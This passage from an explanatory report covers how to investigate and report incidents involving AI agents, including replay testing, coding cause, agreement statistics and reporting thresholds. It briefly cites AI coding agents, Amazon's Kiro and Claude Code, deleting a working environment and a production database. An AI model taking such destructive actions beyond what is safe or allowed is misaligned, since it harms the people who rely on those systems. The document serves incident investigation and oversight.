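Seventeen is a bare minimum, because the formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when samples are this small. Testing several steps also raises the chance of a false alarm, to nearly one in five for four harmless steps. About 35 runs on each side would allow for both problems. Testing all four steps of the ambulance agent, each with its own placebo, would then take 280 runs.

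Canale and Soulis used five continuations, which is enough to compare models across 62 failures but too few to establish the cause of a single failure. Suppose a correction succeeds in three of five runs and the placebo in none. If the correction had no effect and three of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would fall in the same group of five one time in six.

### What fits in an afternoon

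If each run of the ambulance agent takes a minute, 280 runs take under five hours in sequence, or about half an hour if ten run at once. A prepared team can also manage longer runs. Canale and Soulis completed 6,258 continuations in about a week, and Luan and colleagues finished their repair experiments on 536 failures in two days, but both teams already had working replay software. A company that has never restored one of its agent's runs could easily spend an afternoon getting the first copy to start.

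The software company should first re-run the fatal call about ten times with nothing changed. If the copy never proposes "low", either the restoration is wrong or the failure was rare, and the company needs to know which before it tests any corrections. A rare failure may not recur in Monday's re-runs, so its absence there doesn't rule out that the agent failed on Friday.

If the copy proposes "low" again, it makes sense to test the transcription first, because the call recording shows the correct words. Suppose the copy proposes "low" in 31 of 35 runs with the wrong word and in 3 of 35 with the right one. By evening the company could write that the transcription error probably caused the low ranking, and that the supplier of the language model has not yet confirmed that the copy used Friday's version.

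## Code the case so that a second coder would agree

By Monday evening the software company can explain in a paragraph what probably went wrong. But anyone who wants to count how often AI systems contribute to deaths has to reduce each case to a few labels from a fixed list, which researchers call *coding*. A label is worth counting only if a second person with the same file would choose it too, and there is little evidence that two people would agree on labels about cause.

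### How the main collections word the link

Editors of the AI Incident Database apply the word "implicated" fairly strictly. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count a system as implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system, which is close to the but-for test. They don't decide whether an allegation is true, so they apply this test to the events as the sources report them.

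The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has its own scheme for coding the same incidents. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require that the harm be directly linked to the AI's behaviour and that it would not have occurred without that behaviour. The form that annotators fill in sets a weaker test. They can answer "yes" if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently (AI Incident Database, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*). Two annotators could therefore disagree about a case because one followed the report and the other followed the form.

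The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses language models to sort news events. One model discards unrelated events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify each article about an event, and the event gets the most common label.

A fourth collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also includes events that could have caused harm. The definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote from it doesn't mention AI, so a coder has to look elsewhere for how the system must be linked to the harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), written for that repository, covers damage that "results from the use of" an AI, algorithmic or automation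 system, and has annotators mark each harm "actual" or "potential".

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to label cases in the AI Incident Database (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). One label is for the main cause.

| Collection | Wording on cause | Does the harm have to depend on the AI? | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | "Implicated" | Yes, probably | Human editors |
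| CSET scheme | "Directly linked" to the AI's behaviour | Yes in the report, "may" on the form | Two human annotators |
| OECD monitor | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Not stated | Language models |
| AIAAIC | "Causes or potentially causes harm" | Not stated | Human annotators |
| MIT tracker | Who or what the reports present as the "main cause" | Not asked | A language model |

These differences would affect the ambulance case, in which the caller would more likely than not have died anyway. A strict reader of the first two definitions could exclude it, while someone using the OECD's looser wording could include it. An editor at the AI Incident Database could also list the case by treating the delay, rather than the death, as the harm.

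### One outage with conflicting codes

Two of these collections have entries on the December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, in which the coding tool Kiro reportedly deleted a working environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated" and records that Amazon blames user error, but the machine-assigned MIT label on the same page gives the main cause as "AI", without qualification. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes a malfunction "directly causing operational harm".

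The entries also differ on the number of outages. The OECD's entry covers "at least two outages", a count GeekWire traces to the original Financial Times story, while the AI Incident Database lists one. The OECD's explanation describes the harm as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but its entry labels the type of harm "Economic/Property". The service that failed, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The AI Incident Database lists Cost Explorer as one of the implicated AI systems, although it was the service that failed.

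Much of the conflict over cause comes from the permissions Kiro had. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) relays that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. If that account is right, "AI" and "human" are equally defensible answers, and a form that requires one main cause makes coders disagree even when they accept the same facts.

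An older case shows the opposite problem, where an AI system was present but didn't contribute to the harm. In December 2017 a driverless metro train on a trial run in Delhi crashed through a depot wall. Hoffmann and Frase use it as their example of a harm that is *not* an AI harm, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance. The AI Incident Database still includes it as *Incident 31*. Its machine label lists a human as the main cause but puts the crash under AI systems' "lack of capability or robustness".

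Under the 2026 guide, an editor would probably reject the Delhi crash, because an unbraked train would roll whether or not AI was involved. The AI Incident Database carries a warning that some of its incidents don't meet CSET's definition of AI harm, so a count of all its rows covers more than harms to which AI contributed.

### Where careful coders part ways

No amount of training would remove all of this disagreement. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that it is sometimes impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI. They distinguish information that someone holds but has not published from information that is lost, for instance because nobody kept the logs. A law that forces companies to report can fix only the first problem.

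The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of the schemes Paeth and colleagues reviewed, includes this uncertainty in the code. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", quote the text they relied on and give their reasoning, and a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the label. For the Amazon outage, the misconfigured permission would be "known", because Amazon admits it, and Kiro's decision to delete the environment would be "potential". Two coders who disagree about whether to believe the Financial Times could still agree on both labels. But the taxonomy covers only technical failures, so it doesn't apply when someone uses a working image generator to make a deepfake.

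Thin press coverage causes a less obvious problem, because several reports can repeat one source. The AI Incident Database attaches five reports to the Amazon outage. Three of them, from The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo, repeat the Financial Times story. A fourth is Amazon's denial, and the fifth is a blog post that presents Kiro's role as fact. A coder who traces the reports back finds one newspaper's anonymous sources against one company, rather than four reports against one. The OECD's vote across articles has the same weakness, because it counts ten rewrites of one story as ten votes.

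The OECD's monitor also records events quickly. It collects articles for four days after an event and writes the summary when it adds the entry. According to its own description, later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Investigators took almost two years to clear Autopilot in the crash in Spring, Texas, and a correction that late could appear in the monitor as a second incident.

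Coders also have to decide where one incident ends. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to accuse families wrongly of fraud. Nobody is sure when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued for years as authorities took children into foster care. The scandal could be counted as one incident or thousands. Atherton and McGregor call a repeat by the same system, with similar causes and harms, a "variant", and treat it as a distinct incident linked to the first. They also allow separate entries for a campaign and the events within it, so a careless coder can count the same harm twice. If the dispatch agent had misheard "chest" on four calls that month and each caller had come to harm, those would be four incidents under the guide's rule.

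Coders can disagree even about whether anyone was harmed. Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would count the distress to the fans or the referee as harm. Clearer definitions and examples reduced such disagreements among the annotators but did not eliminate them.

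### Why 80% agreement can mean very little

Two coders who agree on 80 cases out of 100 seem to be doing well, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders agree on 80% of the cases, and each answers "contributed" for half the cases. By chance alone they would agree half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

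Now suppose each coder answers "contributed" for 85 of the 100 cases:

| | Coder B: contributed | Coder B: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: contributed | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Coder A: did not | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The coders still agree on 80 cases. But chance would now produce agreement on 74.5% of them (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), so kappa is only 0.22, or (0.80 − 0.745) / 0.255. The coders agree much less often on the rare answer than on the common one. At least one of them chose "did not" in 25 cases, but both chose it in only five.

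Incident databases will tend to have this skew, because editors admit only cases in which an AI system seems to have mattered. A low kappa there means that the file contains little evidence that the coders can tell the two kinds of case apart, but it doesn't prove that they were careless. Researchers should publish all four counts, so that readers can see which answer the coders had trouble agreeing on.

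Few projects that code incidents have published even a kappa. In MIT's pilot, two experts independently coded ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on an ordered scale more than small ones, was 0.31 for how severe the harm was and 0.56 for which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied. For comparison, the experts who labelled failing steps in the TraceElephant benchmark reached 0.64.

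MIT then compared labels from eight language models with those the experts agreed on after discussion. On the EU risk level, four of the models did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two humans on all five sets of labels. That is encouraging, but the researchers refined and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, and they plan to check the result on others. Matching humans who score 0.31 with each other is also a low standard. Opus 4.6 gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, so it is consistent but not necessarily correct.

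Other published figures come from more specialised studies:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and tested agreement on 150 of them. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle missing labels. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system failed. The second result fell below the usual threshold of 0.80, so the paper treats every finding that depends on it as provisional.
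- *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had three people tag five security incidents. On average, the tags they shared made up 71% of all the tags they used. With ChatGPT as a coder, the overlap with the humans was about 55%. Neither figure corrects for chance.

None of these figures measures agreement specifically on whether the AI contributed to the harm. MIT's comes closest, but it combines the "main cause" label with labels for timing and intent. CSET has two annotators code every incident independently and asks them directly about the link to the harm, so it should have the data, but it does not seem to have published how often the annotators agree.

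### What drug safety has learned

When a patient develops a rash after taking a new drug, doctors have to decide quickly whether to report the drug as the cause. In 1981 Claudio Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a scale that replaces this judgement with ten smaller questions, each worth a few points.

Suppose the rash appeared after the patient started an antibiotic (+2). Earlier reports had established that the drug can cause rashes (+1), a doctor confirmed this one (+1), and it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug (+1). Nothing else could explain it (+2). The total is 7, which is "probable" on the scale. If the rash returned when the patient took the drug again, two more points would bring the total to 9, the minimum for "definite". If the patient also had a virus that can cause rashes, the answer about other causes would score −1 instead of +2, and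 the total would drop from 7 to 4, or "possible".

The scale improved agreement in its first test. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 suspected reactions by applying the words "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful" directly, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Weeks later, they scored the same cases with the ten questions, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. This shows that people can learn to score cases the same way, but they could still all be wrong about whether the drug caused the reaction.

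The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization, uses categories instead of points. Under its WHO-UMC system, the assessor weighs the timing, other explanations and what happened when the patient stopped the drug, then chooses "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". If evidence is missing, the assessor chooses "conditional" when more data could settle the case, or "unassessable" when the information is inadequate and nobody can add to it.

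The two methods don't reliably give the same answer. When Belhekar and colleagues compared them in India in 2014, they found a kappa of only about 0.14. A rating of "probable" is therefore of little use unless the report includes the method used to reach it.

AI investigators should copy Naranjo's small factual questions, especially the one about other causes, and the distinction between "not yet" and "never". The scale's points would transfer badly because they suit a reaction that can fade and come back, which a death cannot do. The scale also adds points for earlier reports about the same drug, whose formula stays fixed, while last year's reports about an AI product may concern a different model.

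The software company can replay the fatal call on a copy, while a doctor will rarely give a patient a dangerous drug a second time to see what happens. The replay tests only the agent's ranking, not the effect of the delay.

### What people mean by "main cause"

Another problem with forms that ask for the main cause is that people seem to respond to who chose the harmful act as well as to what made a difference. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The participants rated how much each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

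When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, when the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Yet in their but-for judgements, participants in that version thought the losses depended about equally on the user and the AI.

People also judged humans more harshly for the same act. An AI that chose to hack in pursuit of a general goal scored 79.5, while a human who chose to hack when an AI asked them to make money scored over 92. Ratings of the user fell when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, but ratings of the AI barely moved. The user's score also fell, from 51 to 25, when the story described the AI as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out its plans, although the user's actions were the same.

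The participants were members of the public reading about a deliberate crime, so the numbers don't transfer to trained coders and an accidental death. Given the last result, though, a summary of the ambulance call that lists the speech software, the protocol search and the language model separately might make the dispatcher look less important than one that mentions only "the agent". Both coders should therefore work from the same description, and the form should ask about each party's contribution separately.

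### A coding sheet for the ambulance call

A short sheet can keep involvement, contribution and confidence apart. Involvement is "yes", "no" or "unclear". For contribution, the coder chooses one of these:

- *Probable*: more likely than not, the outcome would have been different without the AI system.
- *Possible*: the chance is between 5% and 50%.
- *Unlikely*: the chance is below 5%.
- *Awaiting data*: named evidence could settle it.
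- *Cannot be determined*: the evidence is gone or never existed.

The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but two coders will agree more often if they share a written threshold than if each decides what "unlikely" means.

Confidence describes the strength of the evidence, not how sure the coder feels. It is high if independent records match or a well-controlled test supports the answer. It is medium if the answer relies on one party's records, a small test or a test with a known gap. It is low if the answer relies on someone's statement or on rates from other cases. A coder can have high confidence in a finding that the system only possibly contributed.

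The sheet below compares the agent with a dispatcher working alone. By Monday, the company has finished its replay, seven of ten dispatchers have rated the recording "high" without help, and doctors have supplied death rates for similar patients.

| Question | Friday night | Monday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI system involved? | Yes. High confidence: the trace and the dispatch computer both show the proposal | Yes. High confidence |
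| Did it contribute to the low priority? | Awaiting data: how dispatchers rank this call unaided | Probable. Medium confidence: ten dispatchers is a small test |
| Did it contribute to the death? | Awaiting data: vehicle positions and medical advice | Possible, at about 20%. Low confidence: the estimate rests on other patients |
| Which step failed? | Potential: transcription, retrieval or ranking | Transcription, a known error that probably caused the ranking. Medium confidence: the model version is unconfirmed |

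The second and third questions need separate lines because their answers differ. If the form had a single box marked "AI contributed?", one coder could answer about the priority and another about the death.

A second person, preferably from outside the ambulance service and the software company, should fill in the same sheet without seeing the first person's answers. Both should keep their original answers when they meet, because agreement reached in a meeting doesn't show how clear the case was. They should also check that they used the same comparison. The agent's contribution to the low priority drops from "probable" to "possible" if one of them compares it with the old questionnaire, which would have ranked only 40% of such calls high. More evidence about Friday night would not resolve that difference.

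## Write the first report and correct it later

By Monday evening, the software company puts the chance that its agent contributed to the caller's death at about 20%. Whether it should still file a report depends on how harmful it would be to report if the agent didn't contribute, compared with not reporting if it did.

### When the chance is high enough to report

Let C1 be the harm done by a needless report and C2 the harm done by a missed one. A needless report takes up the company's and the regulator's time, and can put a sound product under suspicion. If a report is missed, the same fault can kill someone else, because nobody has warned the other ambulance services that use the agent.

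If p is the chance that the agent contributed, filing a report has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C2. Filing is cheaper when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed report costs 20 times as much as a needless one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. The ambulance case, at 0.20, is well above it. Twenty is only a guess, but the answer doesn't depend much on it:

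| Cost of a missed report, relative to a needless one | Report when the chance exceeds | Report the ambulance case at 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 | No |
| 4 times | 0.20 | Either choice costs the same |
| 9 times | 0.10 | Yes |
| 20 times | 0.05 | Yes |
| 100 times | 0.01 | Yes |

With a threshold this low, the company rarely needs a precise estimate. On Saturday morning nobody has worked out the 0.20 yet, but at a ratio of 20 the company would have to be more than 95% sure that the agent made no difference to justify staying silent, and it has no grounds for that confidence.

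The ratio should reflect the costs to everyone, because a company that counts only its own will report too little. Suppose a needless report costs the company €10,000, and a missed one costs it €200,000 if the regulator finds out. If the regulator is certain to find out, the company's threshold is also 0.05. If the regulator finds out only one time in ten, the expected cost of not reporting drops to €20,000 and the threshold rises to 0.33, so the company would not report the ambulance call.

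Legal reporting duties apply regardless of whether a mistaken report or a missed one would be worse. After a death, for example, the EU's AI Act requires a report even if the AI system's role is only suspected. Comparing the two mistakes helps most where reporting is voluntary or where the law describes a probability in words that nobody has turned into numbers. The European Commission's draft guidance uses such words. It counts an incident as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, and adds cases where this is "reasonably likely" or "more probable". A 20% chance could count as "reasonably likely" but would not count as "more probable". A company that can't tell which phrase applies should consider which mistake would be worse.

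### When to check first

Checking before reporting makes sense only if the result could push the estimate below the threshold. A second medical opinion might move the ambulance estimate to 0.10 or 0.30, but the company should report in either case, so it can file now and add the opinion in an update. It should check the vehicle positions before filing, because that normally takes minutes and could show that no free ambulance was close enough. In that case, the ranking made no difference and there may be nothing to report.

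Suppose instead that a contractor holds the vehicle data and needs several days to supply it. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that no ambulance was free, so for now the chance that the agent contributed is 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14. Suppose also that a needless report does 1 unit of harm, and that each day of delay does 1 unit if the agent did contribute. Waiting for the data avoids a needless report 30% of the time, which prevents 0.30 units of harm on average, but each day of waiting adds an average of 0.14. Waiting two days is therefore just worthwhile, because it adds 0.28, but waiting three days is not, because it adds 0.42.

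In the EU, the company must report a death immediately once it suspects its system contributed. The draft guidance also favours filing early in other doubtful cases. For example, if a provider still can't tell after two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, it should submit an initial report.

### What a first report should contain

A first report needs the known facts, the suspected causes with a stated confidence, a list of what nobody has checked, and the date of the next update. The software company's first two reports might look like this:

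| | First report, Saturday morning | Update, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The agent proposed "low" and the dispatcher accepted. The ambulance was slow and the caller died | The caller said "chest" and the agent transcribed "test". An ambulance was free nearby |
| Suspected | An error in transcription, retrieval or ranking may have contributed. Low confidence | The transcription error probably caused the "low" ranking. Medium confidence. It possibly contributed to the death, at about 20%. Low confidence |
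| Not checked | The call recording, the vehicle positions, the medical evidence and the model version | The model version, which the supplier has not confirmed |
| Action taken | Dispatchers are ranking calls themselves. The company has copied the software and not changed it | The company plans to change the transcription software, and describes the change here before making it |
| Next update | Tuesday | The following Tuesday, or when the supplier replies |

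The third row is the easiest to leave out, but without it, a regulator who sees no mention of vehicle positions might assume that the company checked them and found no problem.

The update should also identify any errors in the first report, which should stay on file. If the company had written on Saturday that the agent fetched an outdated protocol, its Tuesday update should say that the protocol was current and the transcription was at fault. A regulator who receives a second version that doesn't point out the correction may keep looking for the outdated protocol.

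### What the official forms ask for

The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), requires little about cause in the first report. The company must give a free-text description that includes "likely causality", but root causes can wait for the final report. Section 4 has space for preliminary conclusions and for the investigations the company still plans, and a field elsewhere in the form is for the expected date of the next report.

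Companies can also use the template to withdraw a report, by choosing "non-reportable incident" as the type of final report and giving the reason in a box. This makes a needless report less of a burden, which lowers the threshold for filing one. If the vehicle data had shown on Tuesday that no ambulance was free, the company could have closed the case with a one-paragraph explanation.

The OECD's alternative, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion is how the AI system relates to the incident. The person reporting can answer that the system contributed to the incident, directly caused it or failed to act, or can choose human error, a breach of the law, "overreliance and intentional misuse", or "other". They can choose several answers and explain each.

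| | Commission's draft template | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, at the start | Free text on "likely causality" | A mandatory choice from a list, with free text |
| Deeper causes | Final report | Optional questions on the training data, the model and interactions between systems |
| A way to mark a cause as uncertain | Only in the wording | Only in the wording |
| Software version | Has its own field | Optional |
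| Date of next report | Has its own field | None |

Answers chosen from the OECD's list are easier to count and compare, but the list pushes people to commit too early. On Saturday morning the software company would have to pick "contributing factor" or write "not yet known" under "other". The list also combines overreliance with intentional misuse, although a dispatcher who trusts the agent too much has little in common with someone who abuses it. Because the system's name and version are optional, someone could report an AI system as the direct cause of a death without identifying it. Making those fields optional makes some sense on a form that bystanders can also use, but a provider should always give the version.

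The Commission's open question has the opposite weakness, because a company could write "under investigation" and leave the regulator with nothing to act on. Sidhu and colleagues propose a compromise, a form that lists factors to consider, such as data, user behaviour and governance. They also want reporters to mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown. In their template, though, those labels apply to dates and to the numbers affected, while the list of suspected causes has only a box for "unknown". The labels would help most with causes, since a reader could then see that the wrong transcript is known but its effect on the caller is an estimate.

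### Early accounts that misled

Cruise's first report on the October 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian, although the company had video of it. Another vehicle had thrown the pedestrian into the car's path, so the software's part in the first impact was open to argument. But the dragging happened when the car tried to pull over after stopping, which was the software's own decision. Someone who read only the report would have missed the system's clearest contribution to the harm. A first report can leave out what nobody has established, but not facts the company knows that would change the reader's view of the cause.

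After the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, officials said early on that nobody had been driving, which cast suspicion on Autopilot. Investigators later cleared it. Responders had seen only that nobody was in the driver's seat when they found the car. The driver had probably moved after the impact, so officials would have had nothing to correct if they had reported only what responders saw.

Amazon's dispute with the press is harder to settle, partly because of how the company worded its replies. The Financial Times story about Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, also reported a second outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies can be true if something failed in a system that customers don't use, but someone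 who read only Amazon's statement would conclude that there was no second incident.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 about Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) describes four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. An internal document prepared for a review meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

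Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* quotes the company's fuller explanation that none of the incidents involved "AI-written code", but that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If the engineer would not have made the mistake without that advice, the agent contributed to the outage, just as the dispatch agent would have contributed by fetching an old protocol. Amazon can reasonably argue that the wiki and its own safeguards were more important causes, but the outage would still not be "unrelated to AI".

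Drafts change, and the person who removed the line may have had good evidence that it was wrong, so the deletion doesn't prove concealment. But if newspapers later report a deletion, it looks like concealment whatever the motive. A dated correction with a reason would have let readers judge whether the change was justified.

An engineer named Alexey Grigorev gave a better account after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, erased a database holding years of course data. According to Nolan, a setup mistake on a new laptop had led the tool to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev also admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes. His account shows what he and the tool each did, and that the database would probably have survived if either had acted differently. Grigorev was a single engineer with no shareholders to reassure, so it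 must have been easier for him to be candid.

### A flowchart tried on ten incidents

Whoever receives these reports has to decide which ones need more attention. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tried it on ten documented incidents. The first of its eight criteria is whether AI was a causal factor. The others cover excluded fields such as the military, dangers that call for immediate action, links to earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible harm and near misses. The flowchart classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

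The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. It had more trouble with small harms that add up. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images of people an hour. A single image might not be severe enough to escalate, so the case passed only after the assessors grouped the images. They did the same for psychological harm from chatbots, where nobody could say whether a single conversation had caused the harm.

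Even the grouped results look generous. The severity test requires level 4 on a five-level scale, and Gomez and colleagues found that neither case reached that level in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the flowchart has no way to add categories together. The "escalate" labels therefore seem to reflect the assessors' judgement more than the flowchart.

Two of the discards are questionable, though Gomez and colleagues don't count any as errors. In one, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Help with chemical or biological weapons triggers immediate escalation in the flowchart, but only after an incident passes the causation test. If missing a real case of this kind is 1,000 times as bad as filing a needless report, a report is justified when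 the chance that AI contributed is above about 0.001. A lack of confirmation doesn't show that the chance is lower than that. It would be better to assess the possible severity first and then decide how much evidence of causation to require.

In the other case, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treat the AI as a possible means of detection outside the causal chain. But people expect a monitoring system to lead to warnings about such conversations, and a failure to prevent a harm can contribute to it. The third case, about military targeting, was discarded because military uses were excluded, not because of any finding about cause.

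The same team built the flowchart, chose the incidents and judged the results, so the test can't give an error rate. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have decided some cases differently.

### Would low thresholds flood regulators?

A threshold of 0.05 produces many needless reports by design. If the average chance of contribution among reported cases is 0.15, then AI made no difference in about 85 of every 100. Once a regulator has more reports than it can read in time, each needless report does more harm because it also delays a serious one. If that harm tripled, the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 3/23, or about 0.13. The ambulance case would still qualify, but many weaker cases would not.

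In its draft guidance, the Commission also warns of reports on incidents that need no action from the authorities, and it filters reports by the seriousness of the harm. A breach of fundamental rights, for instance, is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this high bar as a way to prevent a flood of reports. Filtering by harm fits the cost rule better than demanding more proof of cause, because missing a minor harm does little damage and proof of cause is hardest to get in the first few days.

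However, the filter can miss small harms that add up to a large one. A credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses one person a loan has not caused a large-scale harm, so a lender that looks at each refusal separately may never report the pattern.

Other fields have found ways to manage broad reporting. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance (DORA) require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause, and set measurable thresholds such as an outage of more than 24 hours. The World Health Organization's rules require notification of even a single case of smallpox, whatever its severity. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside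 voluntary channels.

These examples show that regulators can run broad reporting systems for decades. They are weaker evidence that the systems catch serious problems, since the existence of a rule doesn't show how many serious reports went unread. AI regulators also start at a disadvantage because they have no agreed categories of harm and too few recorded incidents to know what rate is normal. Still, it seems manageable to require a short report of each serious harm, even when the evidence that an AI system contributed is weak. Reporting minor harms and near misses could be voluntary until regulators know how many to expect.

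Several weak reports can also together make it likely that an AI system contributed to at least one harm. Suppose four ambulance services each report a death, and the same agent has a 20% chance of having contributed to each. If the cases are independent, the chance that it contributed to at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

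## Record in advance what a fast answer needs

On Tuesday the software company still can't say which version of the language model ranked Friday's call. If the agent had stored the version with each answer, somebody could have looked it up on Friday night. Much of the delay in the ambulance case comes from missing records like this one, which would have been easy to keep but are sometimes impossible to reconstruct after an incident.

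The times in this table are rough estimates for the ambulance call.

| Question | Record that answers it | Time with the record | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the AI system involved? | A run number stored with the dispatch entry | Minutes | Hours of interviews and comparing clocks |
| Which version was it? | The versions of the model, its instructions and the software, stored with each run | Minutes | Days of waiting for suppliers |
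| What did it see? | The inputs to every step, including the protocol text | Under an hour | Unlimited, if nobody kept the text |
| Which step failed? | All steps in order, with their types and outputs | An hour or two for a shortlist | Days, and the result may be a guess |
| What did the dispatcher do with the proposal? | What the screen showed, and the times of the proposal and the click | Minutes | As long as an interview, but it rests on memory |
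| Would it happen again? | A runnable copy of the agent and the outside data it read | An afternoon of re-runs | Weeks of rebuilding, perhaps without success |

None of these records shows whether a faster ambulance would have saved the caller.

### Twelve requirements for a useful trace

Mahale, who built the four-step chain for testing replay methods, also drew up twelve requirements for the records of high-risk agents. Most are included because a causal calculation would fail without them. No provider has tried to meet the requirements in a live deployment, and the costs are reasoned estimates, not measurements.

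| What to record or arrange | In the ambulance run | Level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number each run and step, and note whose output each step used | The ranking used the result of the protocol search | 1 | Low |
| Label the type of each step | Model call, tool call, retrieval, memory or branch | 1 | Low |
| Keep every input and output, or a hash of it with the content stored elsewhere | The sentence containing "test" | 1 | Grows with use |
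| Fix the rule that decides the outcome | "Did the agent propose 'low'?" | 1 | Low |
| Compute random numbers from a recorded key | The draws that picked each word | 2 | Free at design, impossible later |
| Keep the probability of each word the model could have picked | 60% for "low", 40% for "high" | 2 | High |
| Record the model version, software and chips | The version the company can't confirm on Tuesday | 2 | Low |
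| Declare which tools are safe to run again | The protocol search is safe; a tool that sends an ambulance is not | 2 | Low |
| Save the outside data each tool read, with the time | Friday's edition of the protocol | 2 | Grows with use |
| Keep the record as long as the technical documentation | Ten years under EU law | 3 | A policy decision |
| Use one key across companies and list who holds what | The same run number at all three organisations | 3 | Needs everyone's agreement |
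| Report whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a ratio was undefined | The share of the error's effect that went through the protocol search | 3 | Low |

Level 0 is what the EU's AI Act requires of a provider: a general description of the system, plus logs in whatever detail the provider chooses. At level 1, an investigator can reconstruct the steps of a run in order. At level 2, they can change one step and re-run the rest. Level 3 adds what is needed to defend a finding against a hostile reader. Each level includes those below it. Mahale considers the move from level 1 to level 2 the important one, because investigators can't test which step caused the outcome below level 2.

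Half of the list takes little work, because it changes only what the software records. The fixed outcome rule, for example, lets the company count how often the re-run agent fails by checking whether it proposed "low". If the company used another language model to judge whether each answer was dangerous, variation in that model's judgments would add noise to every result.

Most programs take each random number from a running sequence. If a changed step makes the agent use more numbers than before, every later step gets different ones. The software can avoid this by computing each number from the run, the step and the repeat number, so that a re-run can reuse the original numbers. Mahale calls this the most important requirement to adopt early, since nobody can add it after the run.

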